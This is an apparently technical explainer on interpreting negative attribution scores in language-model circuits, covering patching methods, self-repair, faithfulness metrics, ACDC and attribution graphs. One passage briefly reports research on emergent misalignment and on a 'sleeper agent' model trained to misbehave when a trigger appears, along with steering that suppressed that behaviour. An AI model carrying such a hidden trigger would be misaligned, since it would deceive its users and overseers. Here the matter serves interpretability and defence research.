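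Relevance patching needs a further rule for Llama's MLP layers because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. An ordinary gradient counts such a product twice, so the rule halves the gradient. The scores of all the inputs then add up to the output, but an individual score may not match the effect of ablating that input. If each factor is 10 and a feature contributes 1 to each, removing the feature lowers the product by 19, from 100 to 81. The ordinary gradient gives 20, and the halved one gives 10. If the feature also had a direct effect of −15, its exact score would be +4, but relevance patching would give −5.

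Despite these problems, the method often agrees well with exact patching. *RelP* compared estimated scores with exact ones for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on 100 IOI prompts, and found a correlation of 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. A high correlation mostly reflects agreement on the large scores, so many small ones could still have the wrong sign.

The advantage is smaller for larger components. On a benchmark for finding circuits of whole heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 for both relevance patching and attribution patching, compared with 0.10 and 0.16 for two forms of integrated gradients.

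One of those two forms moves only the component's own activation step by step, while the other moves the whole input step by step and multiplies the average gradient by the component's total change. Arora and colleagues point out that the second is only an approximation, because the activation may change unevenly along the way. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 3 while the gradient is 1, then falls to 1 while the gradient is 2. Adding up the effects of the steps gives $3 \times 1 - 2 \times 2 = -1$, but the approximation gives $1 \times 1.5 = +1.5$.

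### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla

An exact score can also mislead, because it measures the total effect. A component whose direct effect favours the right answer gets a negative score if its indirect effect is larger and in the opposite direction.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the two effects in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, as it answered multiple-choice questions with the letters A to D. The researchers measured how much each component directly raised the correct letter's logit relative to the mean of the four letters' logits. They selected 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, which together accounted for 80 per cent of the positive direct effect.

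To measure total effects, they inserted a component's activation from one question into a run on another and recorded the change in the logit of the first question's correct letter, again relative to the other letters. A positive change means that the component supports that letter, so the sign matches the convention used here.

The direct and total effects agreed only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Head 24.18 had a small direct effect but a large total effect, because it supplies information that other heads use to find the right letter. On questions where the answer was B, almost all 45 components had negative total effects.

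Lieberum and colleagues could not explain the result for B, but they suggest that later components may have compensated for the change, or that combining activations from two questions may have had unintended effects. Part of the mismatch may also have arisen because they selected the components by their average direct effect over all the questions, while most of the MLP layers mainly helped with only one or two letters. Putting in all 45 activations together still recovered most of the model's performance, so the separate scores do not show that these components generally work against the right answer.

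### How self-repair changes ablation scores

Later components often offset the removal of an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If $D$ is the head's original direct effect, its replacement has almost none, and $R$ is the amount of self-repair, the ablation score is approximately

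$$A \approx D - R .$$

In one example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2 because self-repair by later components restores the other 0.3. The table lists other cases.

| Direct effect $D$ | Self-repair $R$ | Ablation score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | a helpful head looks less important |
| +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 | a helpful head looks harmful |
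| +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 | removal also damages later components |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | a negative head looks less negative |
| −0.5 | −0.7 | +0.2 | a negative head looks helpful |

Rushing and Nanda removed heads one at a time on ordinary text, using several families of models. On average, self-repair was incomplete for many heads in later layers, as in the first row. But it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, in which case removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A negative score on a single prompt is therefore weaker evidence of harm than a consistently negative score over many prompts.

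### Negative heads as a cause of self-repair

The negative heads in GPT-2 Small are themselves a source of self-repair. McDougall and colleagues removed the Name Mover Heads on IOI and measured every later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). The share of self-repair due to head $c$ is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)} .$$

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39 per cent. They normally suppress "Mary" because the Name Mover Heads have predicted it, so they suppress it less when that prediction is removed. Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the Name Mover Heads copy it, and start to copy the name themselves when those heads are missing.

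Suppose the Name Mover Heads directly add 3 to the logit difference, the negative heads subtract 1 in response, and the backup heads add nothing. Without the Name Mover Heads, the negative heads subtract nothing and the backup heads add 1. The logit difference falls from 2 to 1, so the Name Mover Heads score only +1 despite their direct effect of +3. The negative heads' score also depends on which other heads are present, since it is −1 in the intact model and zero without the Name Mover Heads.

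One negative head can also compensate for the removal of another. When McDougall and colleagues removed head 10.7, the token it would have suppressed remained a strong prediction, and head 11.10 often suppressed it instead. On the IOI task, this makes head 10.7's ablation score less negative than its direct effect.

### Compensation by the normalisation step

The final normalisation step can cause self-repair without help from another head or MLP layer. It divides the residual stream by a scale that grows with the stream's norm. Removing a head usually reduces that norm, so the model divides the remaining components by a smaller number and they contribute more to the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30 per cent of self-repair of direct effects.

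Let $m$ be the metric, $D$ the head's direct effect, and $\rho$ the original scale divided by the scale after removal. If nothing else changes, the head's score is

$$A = m - \rho\,(m - D) .$$

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is +0.2 and the normalisation scale shrinks by about 2 per cent when the head is removed ($\rho = 1.02$), the score is $15 - 1.02 \times 14.8 \approx -0.10$. Removing the head raises the right token's logit, even though the head's direct effect supports that token. If the metric were instead a logit difference of 3.56, the average on IOI, the score would be positive, at +0.13, because the normalisation step would have a smaller value to amplify.

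The baseline affects how often this happens. For one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Removing the head reduced the scale on all of these tokens with a zero baseline, on 98.75 per cent with an average baseline and on 90.66 per cent with a resampled one. Setting another head's output in that layer to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect was positive. No later head or MLP layer could have compensated, so the change must have come from normalisation.

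### Which errors can reverse a sign

All of these problems can reverse a score's sign, but only under certain conditions. The first row of the table assumes that the metric moves in one direction as the activation rises.

| Source of the problem | Only the size changes if | The sign can reverse if |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two baselines | both are below the original activation, or both are above it | the original activation lies between them |
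| Gradient estimate | the metric moves in one direction between the baseline and the original activation | the metric changes direction between them |
| Relevance patching | the effects it omits or misjudges are too small to outweigh the rest | those effects are large enough to decide the total |
| Response of later layers, including self-repair | it offsets less than the whole direct effect | it offsets more than the whole direct effect |

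## Tests that tell the explanations apart, and whether negative features belong in a circuit

The four readings of a negative score lead to different predictions about whether the feature acts through what it writes or by changing where heads attend, whether its score stays negative when the metric and baseline change, and whether it improves the model's predictions on ordinary text.

Suppose attribution patching gives a feature a score of −2 on the IOI prompt about the bag. The feature is active at the final token, and the model's logit difference is 3. The table shows what each reading predicts.

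| Test | Supports "John" | Does useful work that the task hides | Draws a head to "John" | Owes its sign to the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ablation, several baselines | about −2, stable sign | about −2, stable sign | about −2, stable sign | score vanishes or changes sign |
| "Mary" compared with a third name | about 0 | depends on the hidden work | between −2 and 0 | may turn positive |
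| Removal with attention frozen | about −2 | no prediction | about 0 | no prediction |
| Removal from heads' query input only | about 0 | no prediction | about −2 | no prediction |
| Strengthening the feature | "John" gains steadily | no prediction | attention to "John" rises, then levels off | no prediction |
| Removal on ordinary text | no prediction | log-loss rises | no prediction | no prediction |

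Many cells contain no prediction because the explanations are compatible. For example, a feature can draw attention to "John" on this prompt and still lower the loss on web text.

### Removing the feature and repeating the measurement

The first test is to set the feature to zero and run the model again. If the logit difference rises from 3 to 5, the exact score is −2. If it stays at 3 or falls, the gradient estimate was wrong and there is no negative effect to explain. Repeating the test with the feature set to its average value, and then to its value on the corrupted prompt, shows whether the sign depends on the baseline.

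The sign should also hold across samples of prompts. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored the connections between components, called edges, on ten samples of the same data. In GPT-2 Small on IOI, 9.1 per cent of edges had a positive score on some samples and a negative one on others. In Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, 6.5 per cent did. To filter out such edges, they resample the data $\tau$ times with replacement and compute the interval

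$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}},$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's scores. They keep the edge only if the interval lies entirely on one side of a threshold. This interval is narrower than a standard one, because the standard deviation across resamples already estimates the uncertainty in the score. A feature that passes may therefore still have an uncertain sign.

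Even a stable sign may have been produced by later layers. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by holding some later components at their original values during the ablation, so that they cannot compensate. With ordinary ablation on IOI, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the Name Mover Heads 0.14. When the researchers averaged over random choices of which later components to hold fixed, the order reversed, with the backup heads at 0.60 and the Name Mover Heads at 1.16.

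If holding all later components fixed changed the imagined feature's score from −2 to +1, the feature's direct effect would favour "Mary", and the negative sign would come from how later layers respond to it. That response might not be self-repair, because holding a head's output fixed also prevents the feature from changing where the head attends. The attention tests are therefore needed before concluding that later layers are compensating.

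### Checking which logits moved

Suppose that, with the feature present, the logits are 7 for "Mary", 4 for "John" and 1 for a third name, "Tom". All tokens other than "Mary" and "John" have a total softmax weight of $e^7$. At least three different effects on the logits would give the same score of −2:

| What the feature does | Mary minus John | Mary minus Tom | Mary's log-probability | Reading it favours |
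|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to John's logit | −2 | 0 | −0.02 | support for a competing answer |
| Subtracts 2 from Mary's logit | −2 | −2 | −0.58 | suppression of the right answer |
| Adds 2 to Mary's logit and 4 to John's | −2 | +2 | +1.41 | promotion of names, which the metric hides |

In the last row, removing the feature would make the model less likely to output "Mary". The feature harms only the choice between the two names.

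This test doesn't show how the feature moved the logits. A head that shifts its attention from a neutral token to "John" also raises John's logit, and one that attends less to "Mary" lowers Mary's.

### Separating content from attention

To find out how the feature affects the output, an experimenter can remove it again while holding every attention pattern fixed at its value from the intact run. If the score stays at −2, the feature acts through content that it writes or that heads copy from it. If the score goes to 0, the feature acts by changing where heads attend. A score of −0.5 would mean that changes in attention account for the other −1.5.

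The next step is to remove the feature from one input of the later heads at a time. The imagined feature is active at the final token, so it mostly influences attention through the heads' queries. If removing it from the query input alone raises the logit difference from 3 to about 5, while removing it from the value input changes almost nothing, that is strong evidence that the feature misdirects attention. Repeating the edit on one head at a time would show which heads are responsible.

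For a feature at an earlier token, the key and value inputs matter instead. The earlier example of a feature at "John", which slightly improved the token's content but drew much more attention to it, shows why both edits are necessary. Removing that feature gives a score of −2.28 for the key input alone, +0.44 for the value input alone, and −2.03 for both together. The separate scores add up to −1.84 rather than −2.03 because the benefit of better content depends on how much attention the token receives.

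The refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku passed the query-only version of this test. *Feature-Resolved Attention* (Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues, ICML 2026) provides more evidence that the QK circuit can control behaviour. Its method splits attention into contributions from individual features, so the QK circuit can be edited separately. In models with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broadly harmful behaviour, editing the QK circuit gave close to 40 per cent more control over the behaviour than conventional steering.

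They also studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. In TinyStories-33M, a very small model, steering based on their decomposition completely suppressed the bad behaviour, and in 20 per cent of cases the model produced the original text word for word. These results show that edits to attention can have large and precise effects, but not whether any feature's attribution score is positive or negative.

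### Strengthening and weakening the feature

Steering a feature in both directions shows whether its effect is proportional to its activation. If the feature writes directly in favour of "John", doubling its activation should change its effect on the logit difference from −2 to about −4. The effect of a feature that acts through attention does not scale this way. In the two-token example, a feature that adds 2 to John's attention score changes the head's contribution by −2.28, but one that adds 4 changes it by only −2.89, because "John" already has most of the attention.

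Weakening the feature should raise the logit difference in both cases. If it doesn't, or if a random direction of the same length has a similar effect, the steering results don't support a specific role for the feature. The model's answers can also help distinguish support for "John" from suppression of "Mary".

Experimenters should record attention in several layers while they steer. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) steered SAE features in Gemma 2 9B and measured attention to the right answer in the text. Many features with strong effects on the answer raised this attention in most heads of a later layer that mattered for the task. Some of the same features clearly lowered it in the layer right after the edit, so someone who checked only that layer could conclude that they draw attention away from the answer. The study suggests that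 these features work by activating other helpful features.

### Examining ordinary text

The final test is to remove the feature on a broad sample of text and measure the log-loss on the tokens where it is active, because the average over all tokens can hide a real benefit. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand and reduces the loss there by 0.05, removing it raises the overall average by only 0.00005.

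If ablating the feature on text outside the IOI task raises the loss at the tokens where the feature is active, the feature is useful in ways the task doesn't measure. If the loss falls, the feature is harmful more generally. Reading the texts that activate the feature can suggest what it does, but those texts also need to come from outside the task.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for examining attention heads on a wide range of text, and found that a head's general behaviour rarely matches what it appears to do on a narrow task. Researchers had already identified one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps track line width by attending from one line break to an earlier one. The same head also attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These behaviours form separate clusters in the head's activations, which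 suggests they are unrelated.

Luger and colleagues identified the attention head's behaviour on years but could not predict its limits. The feature interactions suggested that it would cover all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

Luger and colleagues also returned to one of the heads that select answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts where its attention was strongest were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it when the model is about to repeat it, including in dialogues and sentiment classification. Different features are active in each case, but the head's key weights map them to similar directions. They think this is probably one general behaviour, though they have checked only a few examples.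 A feature that redirects this head on multiple-choice questions could therefore also affect the model's behaviour on many other kinds of text.

Another head suggests how such a feature's score could change sign between tasks. Each of 185 sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, but one of the five did not belong. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's weights help to explain this. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of +0.17, but the head's query for the country and its keys for those cities have a similarity of −0.47.

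If this head copied what it attended to, a feature for the country would score negatively when the right answer was one of the country's cities and positively when the question asked for the odd one out. Luger and colleagues did not test this, and the pattern explains only part of what the head does on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, for example, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" gave 87 per cent of its attention to the word "a". The tokens alone would not have revealed the connection, which was that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell to 8 per cent.

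HeadVis can suggest what a component does, but its case studies do not measure whether the component lowers the loss. Showing that the component helps still requires ablating it on ordinary text, as in the copy-suppression study.

### How a circuit can score more than 100 per cent

Even when the tests have established that a feature has a real negative effect, researchers disagree about whether it belongs in the circuit for the task. A circuit is the set of components or connections that they propose as an explanation of a behaviour. They usually evaluate it by removing everything else and measuring its faithfulness:

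$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m(C)$ is the metric when only the circuit $C$ is intact, $m(M)$ is its value for the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value when all components are ablated. Marks and colleagues treat 1 as the ideal value.

Suppose the imagined feature contributes −2, the other components together contribute +5, and the logit difference is zero when everything is ablated. The full model's logit difference is then 3. A circuit that leaves out the negative feature has a logit difference of 5 and a faithfulness of 5/3, or 167 per cent. It gives the right answer a larger lead than the full model does, so it is a poor account of how the model reaches 3. Adding the negative feature brings faithfulness to 100 per cent.

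Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, argue that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two legitimate goals. One is to find components that improve performance, and the other is to find every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. They give each goal its own measure, with $k$ as the proportion of the model's edges in the circuit:

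$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) increases as the circuit performs better, even beyond the full model's performance. CMD (circuit-model distance) increases with any departure from the full model, so lower values are better. Researchers rank edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

The difference can be large. Nikankin and colleagues report that the benchmark's standard selection method achieved a CPR of 5.6 for Gemma 2 2B on IOI. Its circuits recovered, on average over all circuit sizes, more than five times the gap between the fully ablated model and the intact one.

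One-sided thresholds allow similar overshoot. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85 per cent of the difference in the metric, so a circuit that recovers 167 per cent would pass. The study reports values above 100 per cent without capping them, so readers can at least see the overshoot.

### Selecting by absolute score has its own problem

Keeping negative parts doesn't guarantee a better match at every circuit size. Suppose that three components contribute +4, −3 and +2, for a total of 3:

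| Components kept | Ranked by absolute score | Ranked by signed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133% | 133% |
| 2 | 33% | 200% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

With two components, the circuit chosen by absolute score performs far below the model, while the one chosen by signed score performs far above it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD therefore penalises methods for correctly finding negative components. These components are added early because their absolute scores are large, and they lower the circuit's faithfulness before the positive components that balance them are added.

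As a compromise, Nikankin and colleagues propose filling a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that have the highest positive scores, then choosing the rest by absolute score. On the validation data, this alone lowered CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 for GPT-2 Small on IOI, but it improved results for only three of the six combinations of model and task. The best share of positive edges also varied between combinations, so there is no general rule for how many negative edges to include.

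Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by exact ablation scores on five tasks in three models, then compared circuits chosen by signed score with circuits chosen by absolute score. The signed-score circuits had higher average faithfulness (0.59 versus 0.50), and replacing their heads' activations removed more of the models' task performance (0.64 versus 0.56). But both measures cap performance at the full model's level, so they don't lower a circuit's score for omitting negative heads and exceeding that level. The results favour signed scores for finding the heads that support a task, but don't show which ranking better describes everything the model does.

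Negative contributions can be too large to ignore. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds that the contributions opposing a model's prediction typically sum to 20 times the net total in one model, and that the figure across 18 models is seven. At a ratio of 20, a net total of 1 would consist of +21 and −20. Accounting for 90 per cent of the prediction would then require contributions totalling 0.9 if the target is the net total, 18.9 if it is the positive total, and 36.9 if it is the absolute total.

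In that study, the net target required tens of components, while the absolute target required tens of thousands. A circuit can therefore look small because the parts outside it cancel each other out, even though many of them are active.

Test results also depend on whether researchers select whole components or individual connections. If they keep a whole component because one of its connections helps, they also keep its harmful connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that keeping whole components is a weaker test than keeping only the selected connections, and can make a circuit look better than it is.

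### Why the ACDC researchers prefer KL divergence

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that builds a circuit by deleting edges. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the activation on one edge at a time with its value on a corrupted prompt. If the replacement increases the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently.

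An algorithm that maximised the logit difference would always delete a negative edge, because the deletion improves the metric. An alternative is to match the full model's logit difference, but Conmy and colleagues found this unstable. In one run of an early version of their algorithm, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with a target of 3.55. Deleting a helpful edge lowers the logit difference, which improves the match when the circuit is above the target and worsens it when the circuit is below. The final circuit therefore depends on the order in which the algorithm tests the edges.

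KL divergence avoids this problem because any difference between the circuit's output and the model's raises it above zero. It also works for any next-token prediction without requiring a comparison token. In tests, ACDC recovered the known IOI circuit better with KL divergence (0.869) than with logit difference (0.589), on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But an older pruning method did better with logit difference (0.836 compared with 0.789).

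On IOI, ACDC missed the negative heads when it used the logit difference, and found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds. A calculation with the imagined feature suggests one reason. If "Mary" and "John" are the only possible outputs, removing the feature raises the logit difference from 3 to 5 and gives a divergence of 0.053. Removing a helpful part of the same size lowers it from 3 to 1 and gives 0.170. The model already gives "Mary" most of the probability, so raising the logit difference changes the probabilities less than lowering it by the same amount. At a threshold of 0.1, ACDC would keep the helpful part and delete the negative feature.

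Preferring KL divergence for ACDC is consistent with using the logit difference for exploration, because ACDC has to test whether a whole circuit reproduces the model's output.

### Negative edges and inactive features in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs keep the sign of each edge. When the 18-layer model studied by Ameisen and colleagues completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, features related to basketball have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. The graph therefore shows both support for the answer and suppression of an alternative.

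The sign disappears when the researchers decide which parts of the graph to keep. They replace all edge weights with absolute values and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

They then keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and the most important edges between them. If an output has inputs of +5 and −2, their shares of the influence are 71 and 29 per cent, so a strong negative feature can stay in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also mention a simpler option, setting negative weights to zero, which would change the shares to 100 and 0 per cent.

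Setting negative weights to zero can also remove helpful paths. If one feature suppresses a second, and the second suppresses "Mary", the path from the first feature to "Mary" contains two negative edges but has a positive effect. Using absolute values instead preserves this path, but it can also make two paths look important when their effects of +5 and −5 cancel out. A feature with high influence therefore takes part in strong interactions, but it may or may not help the answer overall.

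To check the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and measured the effects on later features. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between predicted influence and the size of the measured effect was 0.72. The comparison used absolute values, so it supports using influence to find important features, but not to infer the signs of their effects. Their steering experiments do test the signs, usually by reversing a group of features' activations. However, these experiments hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't reveal a negative effect that passes through the QK circuit.

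Inactive features are harder to find than negative ones. Ameisen and colleagues describe features for familiar names that suppress "can't answer" features. When the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar name, this may be partly because the "can't answer" features failed to become active. By default, the graph shows only active features, so it leaves these out. Ablating features to zero would not find them either, because an inactive feature is already at zero and so gets a score of zero.

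The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. They suggest that a more general search could look for inactive features that become active after a single ablation. Averaging over many prompts would not be enough if it weighted each connection by how often the two features were active together. A feature that reliably silences another is never active alongside it, so the inhibitory connection would get a weight of zero.
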